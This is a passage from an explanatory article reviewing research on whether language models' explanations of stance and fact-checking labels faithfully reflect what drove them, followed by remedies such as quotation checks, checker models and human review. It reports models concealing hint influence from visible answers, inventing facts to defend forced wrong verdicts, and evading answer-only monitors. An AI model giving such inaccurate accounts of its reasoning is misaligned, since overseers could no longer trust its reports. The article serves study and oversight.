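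By Claude's judgment, the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters in use explained almost none of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, about twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment could all have contributed to the gap.

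For stance systems, the difference between the hidden reasoning and the visible answer is probably more important. In a separate keyword search, the hint appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 93% of the reasoning passages and none of the answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but answers to exam questions are often short and may leave out most of the reasoning, not only the hint. Either way, a one-sentence reason next to a stance label could omit an influence that is explicit in the hidden reasoning.

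Whether a model discloses a cue's influence also depends on how the cue reaches it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, for example that the user was conservative. The cue came either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of emails, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material. All 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the cue came from a tool (by 8 to 77 percentage points) and when they had to infer the preference.

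A rumor system that looks up profiles would deliver account names and biographies in the same way, as raw tool output. However, the experiment measured whether answers matched the cue, and 43–58% did, depending on the condition. Each scenario appeared with cues for both sides, so an answer that ignored the cue could match it about half the time. Some of the apparently hidden influences may therefore have been chance matches.

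### Names, badges and the model's own beliefs

The apparent speaker can change how a model judges a text. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), a paper on whom language models believe when they check facts, cites experiments in which a speaker's gender changed true-or-false verdicts, party labels shifted annotations, and signs of prestige outweighed merit. These effects can be small. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), telling Mistral that a language model had written a statement lowered its agreement with the statement by 0.85% compared with giving no source, and most other such differences were smaller.

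A cue can also change the explanation without changing the label. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare two summaries of the same document, one written by a language model and one by an older program. They kept the summaries the same but omitted the source names, gave them correctly, swapped them, or replaced them with credible-looking badges that carried no information. They counted the rankings that changed and measured how much the explanation changed when the ranking did not. They report that the explanations shifted substantially toward the source names and badges.

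In a rumor thread, a model could label the reply about cheese "deny" whether or not its author has a verified badge, but adding the badge might change the model's explanation from "the user mocks the claim" to "a verified user contradicts the report". A test that compares only labels would not detect this change. The second explanation would be more worrying for a fact-checker because it presents a joke as testimony.

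It is harder to test whether the model's own belief about the claim drove the label. That belief may be the most important cue for famous rumors, whose outcome the model probably learned in training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined the reasoning of three models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in 65.1% of its reasoning passages for sources classed as "opposing". GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning the conflict in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 mostly stayed faithful.

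These failures would look different in a stance system. Suppose a user's reply confirms a false report that a bridge collapsed, and the model labels the reply "deny" because the report is false. The explanation "The bridge did not collapse, so this post is misleading" may be faithful to the cause of the label even though the label is wrong. A fact-checker can see from it that the label was based on whether the claim is true instead of on the user's position. If the explanation is about the user's tone, the fact-checker can't see what caused the mistake.

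### Do the label and the reason change together?

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a language model to make realistic edits to the input, then compares how much each edited concept affects the answer with how often the explanations mention it. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had a relatively large effect on two models' answers, but their explanations often left it out. The same comparison could show that a stance label depends on a reply's swear words while the explanations mention only its content.

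Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that if an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. They tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of similar cases about topics such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models predicted the tested model's answer to the second case in each pair, with and without its explanation for the first.

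The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides, (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If explanations of stance labels raised the accuracy of such predictions from 80% to 85%, the score would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 25%. Mayne and colleagues found scores between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is evidence against the view that explanations are only rationalizations, because another model should be able to rationalize the same answer just as well.

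The explanations also achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and between 5% and 15% of them misled all five predictors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It continued straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. The stated principle would have led to the same choice both times, so either the victims' sex mattered or the model's choice was unstable.

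Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests based on edits work well for language models. Removing a comma can change an answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers in different runs. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, for example by still predicting a text's sentiment after all its emotional words are removed. Repeated runs and harmless edits address the first two problems. The third is a sign that the explanation is unfaithful if it cites the removed words.

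### Does the label depend on the reasoning?

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence or added a mistake to it, and checked whether the final answer changed. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one algebra problem, the model picked the correct answer, 7.2%, with its original reasoning. When they changed 24% to 20% partway through, the model continued from the wrong number, arrived at 6%, which was not one of the options, and picked 4.67%. The reasoning therefore seems to have influenced the choice.

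Across all the algebra problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. For two sets of grade-school science questions and one of elementary science, it did so less than 10% of the time. Without reasoning, the model answered at least 82% of those science questions correctly, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't solve the problem without it.

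If stance works the same way, the reasoning would have little influence on the label for "No it hasn't, I drove across ten minutes ago", because the opening words make the stance clear. It could matter more for the reply about cheese, where the model has to recognize the sarcasm. This is a guess, and the experiment is too old to show how current models behave.

Reasoning that didn't affect the answer can still describe it correctly. Lanham and colleagues make this point, and present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure. When they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, accuracy did not improve, and when they paraphrased it, accuracy stayed about the same. So the benefit of reasoning did not seem to come just from extra computation or from information hidden in the wording.

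A changed answer isn't conclusive either. Barez and colleagues point out that edited reasoning may be text the model would never have written, which alone can make its behavior unpredictable. An unchanged answer could mean that the model ignored the reasoning or that it detected the mistake. *RFEval* (2026) distinguishes these cases by checking whether the model identifies the step it rejects. In the protocol above, "The word 'Sure' is sarcastic here, so the previous sentence is wrong. Deny" would be a consistent response to the false sentence, but "deny" alone would not. *RFEval* counts a model as faithful only if it is consistent in this way and its reasoning influences its answer.

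### Defending a wrong verdict

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) comes closest to testing all this in fact-checking. Its main model, LLaDA-8B, is a diffusion language model. It starts with a row of blanks and fills them in one at a time, wherever it is most confident, using the whole text as context instead of writing from left to right. A researcher can therefore fix the verdict and have the model fill in the justification, or the other way round.

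The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with human verdicts and justifications. Each prompt gave the evidence as questions and answers, and the model had to decide whether the claim was supported or refuted. Devasier first changed the order of the instructions to give a verdict and a justification.

| Model | Verdict first (%) | Justification first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (8B) | 69.7 | 72.5 |
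| LLaDA (8B) | 86.2 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 89.5 | 88.0 |

Whether the verdict or the justification came first made little difference to accuracy. In both cases, LLaDA reached a verdict within the first few steps and generated most of the justification afterward. Qwen3 was set to reason before answering, so it could reason before giving the verdict in either order. LLaMA could not do so when the verdict came first, but similar accuracy doesn't mean that it gave the same verdicts, since as many could have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. All the results come from single runs.

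Next, Devasier kept LLaDA from giving a verdict until it had written part of the output. Accuracy was 86.6% when it had to write a quarter of the output first, 79.2% at half and 71.9% at 90%. The model often reached the right verdict early and then reversed it as mistakes accumulated in the justification.

Devasier then forced the model to give the wrong verdict and had it write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the correct one. In the other 56%, the justification supported the wrong verdict through faulty logic (37%), invented facts (13%) or other errors (6%). Another language model sorted the justifications into these categories, so the percentages depend on its judgment.

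One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed her appointment but contained no date. When forced to refute the claim, LLaDA wrote that the date was wrong and that she had been confirmed on September 26. A reader without another source could easily believe this.

Finally, Devasier masked words such as "true", "refuted" and "incorrectly" that would give away the verdict, then gave LLaDA these corrupted justifications and asked only for the verdict. Accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% for the human-written justifications from AVeriTeC. Devasier concludes that the verdict depends strongly on the quality of the justification.

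With the corrupted justifications, the model usually labeled supported claims "refuted", but it labeled refuted claims "supported" only about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy was 17.2% on supported claims and 73.4% on refuted ones, which gives 57.3% overall only if about 29% of the claims were supported. Devasier suggests that the model tends to assume that claims under scrutiny are false, and that words such as "hoax" still revealed some verdicts after the masking. Similar words might have helped the model with the human-written justifications.

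Given the same proportions, a program that always answered "refuted" would be right about 71% of the time. LLaMA 3.1 did hardly better in either order, so its results provide little evidence about whether reasoning first helps. LLaDA's accuracy of 71.9% after the longest delay is also hardly better.

The experiment is also very different from stance classification in a rumor thread. It has one main model, two verdicts and evidence chosen in advance, and LLaDA fills in its answers differently from the models in published stance systems. But a researcher can also force a label on an ordinary model by including it in the prompt. With four stances, each reply has three wrong labels to test. It would be useful to know whether a model is more likely to generate a justification for "comment" than for "support" when the reply is a denial, since human annotators also find it hard to tell whether a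 reply takes a position.

### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a model's reasoning should not count as an explanation unless someone has tested it. They list four requirements, which are easiest to see in the explanation that the user mocks the bridge rumor by pairing it with an absurdity:

- Causal relevance: each step matters. Replacing "mocks" with "accepts" should be able to change the label.
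- Causal dependence: the label comes from the stated reasons and not from a hidden motive.
- Completeness: the explanation includes every important cause, such as the account name if it mattered.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic. Barez and colleagues apply this less strictly, because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

One of their arguments is that a language model processes information along many paths at once, while a written explanation describes one sequence of steps. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a memorized pattern for numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

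Barez and colleagues also object to how researchers use such texts. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain-of-thought reasoning. By its classification, 21.7% built a method or safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning reflects the model's computation. They cite a system that detects rumors in short videos as an example of work that may be called explainable because it writes reasons for its results.

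Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. They accept that models often fail to mention a hint, and found this in at least 80% of the relevant cases with three small models. But they consider many of these explanations incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, up to 60% of the time in one setting, so the reasoning had mattered even though it did not mention the hint. A hint can also affect the answer through the reasoning. For example, the name HoaxPatrol might lead a model to look for sarcasm, and the sarcasm it finds might then lead it to answer "deny". The explanation about mockery would then describe a real cause but leave out an earlier one.

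Zaman and Srivastava also let the models answer many times. With 16 explanations from Gemma 3, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint about a professor's opinion rose to nearly 90%. But a fact-checker normally sees only one explanation, and if each had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be 89%. For hints in metadata or visual markers, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention, which suggests that the models rarely put such influences into words.

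The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require an explanation to describe every computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful. They disagree about how much an omission matters, which depends on how the explanation is used. Leaving out the account name does little harm to a fact-checker reading one joke about cheese, but it does a lot of harm to someone deciding whether to let the system label a million replies.

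Others argue that written reasoning is useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete, as long as it sometimes reveals a problem. Barez and colleagues accept this use, as well as using reasoning to communicate with people. They describe evidence that models are less able to hide what they are doing when a task is too hard to solve without written intermediate steps. Most stance labels don't seem to need such steps, so this protection may be weak for rumor threads.

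Monitoring can still catch some errors. If a search of 10,000 stance explanations finds 200 that cite an account name or a badge as a reason, the fact-checkers know that the system uses these cues and can check the affected labels. Finding none wouldn't show that the cues had no effect. In Young's experiment, a monitor that read only GPT-OSS-120B's final answers would have found no mention of the hints that changed those answers.

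## How can a wrong or unfaithful explanation be caught or prevented?

An explanation of a stance label can have three separate faults, and a check that catches one of them can miss the others. All three could occur with the mocking reply to the bridge rumor, "Sure, and the tunnel has turned to cheese":

- The label is wrong. The model takes "Sure" literally and answers "support".
- The post doesn't bear out the reason. The model correctly answers "deny" but explains that the user has just driven across the bridge.
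- The reason didn't drive the label. The model answers "deny" and cites the mockery, but the account name HoaxPatrol tipped the decision.

No published study appears to have tested the remedies below on explanations of rumor stance. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as opinions on political topics, medical questions and fact-checks.

### Letting phrases vote on the label

A reason can't be a mere afterthought if the system needs it to reach the label. In IRIS, a system by Upadhyaya, Nejdl and Fisichella (2025), in *Towards Transparent Stance Detection*, phrases from the post vote on its stance. IRIS deals with opinions on topics, so its labels are favor, against and neutral. It works as follows:

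1. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 copies every phrase from the post that could suggest any of the three stances. In answer to another prompt, it describes the post's language in a few lines, for example how much empathy it shows.
2. A ranker, a model that scores how relevant a text is to a query, compares each phrase with three collections of example posts, one for each stance. This gives each phrase three probabilities.
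3. A phrase counts as relevant to a stance if its probability for that stance is more than 0.3 above the other two. The system selects three relevant phrases, in proportions that reflect the mix of stances among those available.
4. A classifier reads each selected phrase together with the description of the post's language and gives the phrase a stance.
5. The majority becomes the label. If there is no majority, the label is neutral.

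The training formula rewards the ranking step when relevant phrases lead to the correct stance and penalizes it when they don't, so nobody has to mark the right phrases for training.

IRIS scored a macro-F1 of 85.6 on VAST, a set of New York Times reader comments, after training on half of the data. The best earlier system scored 81.4, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 scored 72.8. The table shows what each part of IRIS adds on VAST and on EZ-STANCE, a set of tweets.

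| Version | VAST | EZ-STANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases and ranker only | 79.4 | 68.0 |
| The same, with phrases from Mistral instead of Llama | 73.0 | 55.7 |
| The same, with Llama's own probabilities instead of the ranker's | 75.8 | 66.2 |
| Phrases, ranker and selection | 83.1 | 71.5 |
| All parts, but irrelevant phrases also vote | 84.3 | 72.3 |
| Complete | 85.6 | 74.3 |

Changing the model that copies the phrases lowered the scores by 6.4 and 12.3 points, at least as much as all the steps after the ranker contribute combined. So the label depends heavily on the step that is hardest to inspect. The choice of ranker is also less settled than Upadhyaya and colleagues suggest. They describe theirs as the most effective, but on EZ-STANCE another ranker scored 73.5 in the version with only phrases and a ranker.

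One of their examples shows how the votes can reveal a misleading phrase behind a correct label. A reader comments on remarks by US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The commenter does not find her remarks "any less dignified" than a conservative justice's attack on Hillary Clinton would be, but thinks the court loses dignity when justices enter politics. IRIS correctly labeled the comment "against" by two phrases to one. One of the two phrases, which the ranker gave a 0.75 probability of "against", begins "less dignified than if one of the more conservative justices". Every word of it is in the comment, but without "I do not find" it means the opposite. If it had counted as "favor", the label would have changed.

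A fact-checker can discover this by looking at the phrases and their votes, but not from the label alone. The design's main advantage is that its last step can be traced, though Llama's choice of phrases can't. If an account name led Llama to copy the hostile phrases and skip the friendly ones, that would influence the label, and nothing in the votes would show it. Each phrase's vote also depends on the description of the post's language, so the phrase alone doesn't fully explain the vote.

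Upadhyaya and colleagues tested the phrases by comparing them with words that annotators had marked in 100 posts. IRIS reached an F1 of 0.859, while Llama reached 0.617 when they asked it for the one phrase that best explained its own label. The comparison favors IRIS, because the sample included posts that Llama had labeled wrongly, and a phrase that fits a wrong label will rarely match the annotators' choice. Three students also rated the phrases 4.36 out of 5 for faithfulness, but people can't tell from reading a phrase whether it caused a label.

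For rumors, IRIS would need a fourth collection of examples, and each phrase would have to be paired with the claim and the parent post. Short replies would still be a problem. "Absolutely!" contains only one phrase, so no other phrases could offset a misreading.

### Matching quotations to the post

A program can check whether a quotation is real without interpreting its meaning. *EviGen* (2026), a system that explains medical predictions, converts the quotation and the source to lower case, standardizes spaces and look-alike characters, and then scores how well the quotation matches part of the source. These changes prevent a real quotation from being counted as invented because of a harmless difference in formatting.

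A program that checks quotations by matching characters could accept one that reverses a reply's stance, because "No it has" is part of "No it hasn't". An ellipsis can also reverse the meaning by leaving out a "not". It is safer to match whole words and show the quotation highlighted inside the full post.

Strong models rarely misquote their sources, but their quotations often don't support everything they claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and attach a quotation to every factual sentence. A program checked the wording of the quotations, and a language model judged whether they supported every detail.

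| Model | Sentences with a genuine quotation (%) | Sentences that the quotations fully support (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 |

Almost all of Claude Opus 5's other sentences had partial support. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, its share of fully supported sentences rose to 85.1%. Most of the sentences were therefore sound, but a reader could not have confirmed them from the quotations provided. This gap may be smaller for reasons for a stance, which are shorter than medical advice and have less detail to support.

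Models also have trouble finding the right words to quote. In *SEER* (Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost, 2025), 14 open models had to copy the phrases that express emotion in transcribed speech. The best F1 was 0.673 for single sentences and about 0.41 for passages of five sentences. A common mistake was to find emotional phrases in neutral text. A prompt that requires a quotation for every reply could cause the same mistake, so it should allow the answer "none".

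A stricter check requires the right kind of evidence for each kind of statement. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested this on explanations of credit card recommendations. Each explanation came with a list of its claims and the evidence, names and numbers they relied on, and a program compared the list with the data. After one chance to correct its mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 841 failing claims in 150 explanations. All 841 cited the wrong type of evidence, and only one also contained a number that wasn't in the data. For rumors, an equivalent rule could require a reason for labeling a post "support" to quote words that affirm the claim.

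Sending the failures back to the model helped little. The share of Sonnet's claims that passed rose from 52.1% to 54.3%, but the number of passing claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67. The program also rejected "2400.0" where the data had "2400.00", and it could not check anything the model wrote in the explanation but left out of the list. A stance explanation could similarly quote "Sure" correctly and then add an invented remark about the user's motives.

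### A second model as a checker

Deciding whether a quotation proves anything requires some understanding of the text. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model of the same name, with 8 billion parameters, for finding statements by language models that their sources don't support. The model takes a document and a statement and outputs whether the document supports the statement, along with an explanation.

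A stance system could run two tests with a model that checks whether a document supports a statement. The first test would use the thread as the document and the reason as the statement, to check whether the post supports the reason. The second would use the reason as the document and "the user believes the claim" as the statement, to check whether the reason leads to the label. Both tests are necessary. For example, the reason given for User 5's "support" label in the Ottawa thread is the user's concern, which would probably pass the first test but should fail the second.

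To train FaithLens, Si, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for existing examples. They discarded any that had wrong labels or did not make the correct label more probable to the model being trained. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. FaithLens received one reward for the correct label and another if its explanation led a weaker model, an untrained copy of Llama 3.1, to the correct label.

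On 12 test sets, FaithLens had an average macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 56.3 for the Llama model it was built from. Checking about 1,200 statements cost 10 cents with FaithLens and more than 15 dollars with GPT-5.2. Without the reward for explanations, the average fell only to 85.7, but GPT-4.1's rating of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100. That reward is open to label leakage, since an explanation can earn it by stating the answer.

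Even a good checker raises many false alarms when most reasons are sound. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reasons misdescribe their posts, and a checker catches 86% of these but flags 14% of the sound ones. It would catch 86 wrong reasons, miss the other 14, and flag 126 sound ones. A person could review the 212 flagged reasons much faster than all 1,000, but deleting them automatically would remove more sound reasons than wrong ones.

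FaithLens has also not been tested on jokes or replies to replies. It has only two possible answers, so it can't distinguish a reason that contradicts the post from one that the post neither supports nor contradicts, which is common with ambiguous replies.

### Steering explanations toward the verdict

Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *REFLEX*, tried to prevent bad explanations by changing how a model writes them. They fine-tuned a model to judge claims and explain its verdicts, then compared it with the original model on the training claims and kept those that only one of the two got right. They used the models' activations (the numbers a network calculates while it processes text) to find directions that separate better answers from worse ones. They then shifted the activations along the best direction while the model wrote, and cut passages that went against that direction.

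With Llama 2, this raised macro-F1 from 60.6 to 65.0 on RAW-FC, a set of fact-checked claims, using only 465 examples. ChatGPT rated the explanations slightly less misleading than before, at 1.79 instead of 1.90. Explanations that ChatGPT wrote when given the true verdict scored 1.52.

The gains were unreliable on other data. On LIAR-RAW, another set of claims, a direction learned from LIAR-RAW itself added 0.01 points, while one learned from RAW-FC added 7.54. With Qwen3, a direction learned from LIAR-RAW lowered the score on RAW-FC by 17.31 points. A fact-checking organization would have to retest the method for each new model and topic.

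Steering can also make a wrong verdict harder to detect. In Devasier's experiment, many justifications for wrong verdicts contradicted those verdicts, and steering could remove the contradictions that alert readers to the error. In one part of Kong and colleagues' results, ChatGPT rated explanations of wrong verdicts as barely more misleading than explanations of right ones (1.91 against 1.89).

### Agreement is not faithfulness

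Kong and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it is consistent with its context, including the verdict. By that definition, the explanation that HoaxPatrol is mocking the bridge rumor is faithful even if the model's decision depended on the account name. It would also pass the quotation check and both tests with a second model.

Only changing the input or the reasoning can reveal whether an explanation is unfaithful, as in the four faithfulness tests described earlier. The model can do some of this testing itself. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a check in which the model lists the words that mattered most to its label, then a program removes them and has the model label the text again. In another check, the model edits the text in a way that should change its label, and the program tests whether the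 label changes.

Larger models do better on the second check. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), each doubling of a model's size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the share of edits that changed the label. A larger model may therefore be better at identifying which words affect its labels. But neither check covers influences that the model doesn't name. For example, if the model lists only "tunnel" and "cheese", the program removes those words and leaves HoaxPatrol in place.

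Leaving account names and badges out of the prompt is easier than detecting their influence, but it can't remove the influence of the model's own belief about a rumor.

### Arguing for all four labels

In contrastive checking, the model writes an argument for each stance label (support, deny, question and comment), and a reviewer compares them. An explanation of only one label doesn't show how strong the case for the others is. The method mainly helps catch wrong labels, but it also exposes reasons that would fit two labels equally well.

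*MM-StanceDet* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for posts with images. GPT-4o mini first analyzes the text, the image and any conflict between them, with the help of similar examples. Three copies of the model then each defend a different position, that the post supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral toward it. Another copy judges the debate, with instructions to look for weak reasoning and overlooked conflicts and not just pick the most persuasive argument.

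According to the paper, MM-StanceDet consistently outperforms all other systems, but it has the best score in only 10 of the 22 tests in the paper's tables. For tweets about one company merger, it scored 67.8, while BERT, a much older and smaller model trained on that topic, scored 81.5. Removing the debate, in which the system argues for each label, lowered the average score on every dataset, but by less than removing the separate analysis of text and image. So the debate seems to help, but it doesn't make up for a lack of training on the task, and it requires several times as many calls to the model.

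If the judge is a language model, the order of the explanations can affect its choice. In one of Gupta's experiments, GPT-4o compared 150 pairs of explanations, each in both orders. It chose the explanation shown first 83% of the time, and its choice changed with the order in 66% of the pairs. GPT-4o was judging usefulness without access to the evidence, so a judge that can read the post may do better. With four arguments, a system can run the comparison four times so that each label appears once in each position. If the winner changes, the post should go to a person.

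In the experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues, explanations for both sides helped people when the model's verdict was wrong but confused them when it was right. Stance should be easier for a human reviewer to judge because the reviewer can compare all four arguments with the reply itself, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Sending uncertain posts to a person

Abstention means keeping only high-confidence labels. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), accepting every answer from an AI agent gave 81% accuracy, while accepting only answers above a certain confidence score gave 95% accuracy on 62% of the workload. Out of 100 answers, the system would accept 62, including about three wrong ones, and a person would review the other 38, which would include about 16 of the 19 wrong answers.

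A model's own statement of confidence is a poor source for scores like these. *TRAE* (2026), a system that annotates texts on environmental, social and governance topics, has several agents label each text. Confidence predicted accuracy much better when the system counted it only for texts on which all the agents agreed.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested confidence scores on 18 annotation tasks, including stance and misinformation. They used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every label but writes no explanation. Across the 15 tasks in their main results, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 had a median accuracy of 81.5%, below the 85% or more they had predicted, and covered a median of 37.6% of the items. In a task about empathy, the confident labels were right only 38.3% of the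 time, hardly better than the 37.1% expected without any skill. A team therefore has to check confidence scores on its own labeled replies before relying on them.

When only the items Jev was uncertain about were passed to a large language model, the combination matched or exceeded the large model's accuracy at a quarter to half the cost. In a rumor detection system, this would also limit the cost of explanations to posts that are hard to label.

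Checking only low-confidence labels misses the mistakes that a model makes confidently. If it regularly labels sarcastic denials as comments with high confidence, those errors will be accepted, so a person should also check a random sample of confident labels. Because denials matter so much, the team could also review every post labeled "deny". For the earlier hypothetical model that finds 60% of the denials in Yang and colleagues' data, this means reading 762 of 5,413 posts. This review would remove all the false denials but recover none of the 176 real ones that the model missed.

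A reviewer's label can also be wrong. In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students labeled 40 statements as opposing, neutral or supporting, and all four agreed on only 15. In 94% of comparisons, a language model came at least as close to the other raters' consensus as the individual student did. Reviewers should therefore be able to record doubt and a second choice, as the annotators of SCRum-9 did. They should probably also choose a label before they see the model's explanation, because a fluent explanation of a wrong answer can mislead them.

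### Reviewing one questioning reply

The invented reply to the false rumor about the Germanwings crew's last distress call was "Has anyone released the recording?" A model might label it "support" and explain, "The user asks for the recording, which assumes that the distress call took place."

The label should be "question", because a recording would be evidence about whether the crew made the call. The reason is wrong too. Airliners record cockpit sound throughout a flight, so a recording could exist whether or not anyone made the call.

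| Check | Likely result | Does it catch the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Match the quotation | "The recording" is in the post. | No |
| Require words that affirm the claim | The reply contains none. | Yes |
| Test whether the post bears out the reason | The checker has to notice that a recording doesn't prove there was a call. | Possibly |
| Test whether the reason leads to the label | Someone who assumes that the call took place believes the claim. | No |
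| Steer the explanation toward the label | They already agree. | No |
| Let phrases vote, as in IRIS | One phrase suggests a question and another suggests support, so the vote is tied. | Partly: the label changes, but to neutral |
| Argue for all four labels | The argument for "question" fits the definition best. | Probably |
| Send uncertain posts to a person | Five runs might give "support" three times and "question" twice. | Only if the runs disagree |

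The rule that catches this mistake would also wrongly reject "I heard it too", which supports the claim without repeating it, so the rule should send the posts it flags to a reviewer instead of changing their labels automatically.

The reviewer can correct the label to "question" without knowing why the model chose "support". Finding the cause takes a few more runs. If the reviewer changes the reply to "Is there any proof of this?" and the model still answers "support", the label doesn't depend on the assumption that the explanation cites. The reviewer could then remove the earlier replies from the prompt. Suppose the model now answers "question" in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 4 of 20 when the prompt includes replies from several users who support the claim. In that case, the model has been attributing their stance to this user, and it has probably mislabeled other questions in the thread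 in the same way. The team would need to change the prompt and label the thread again.
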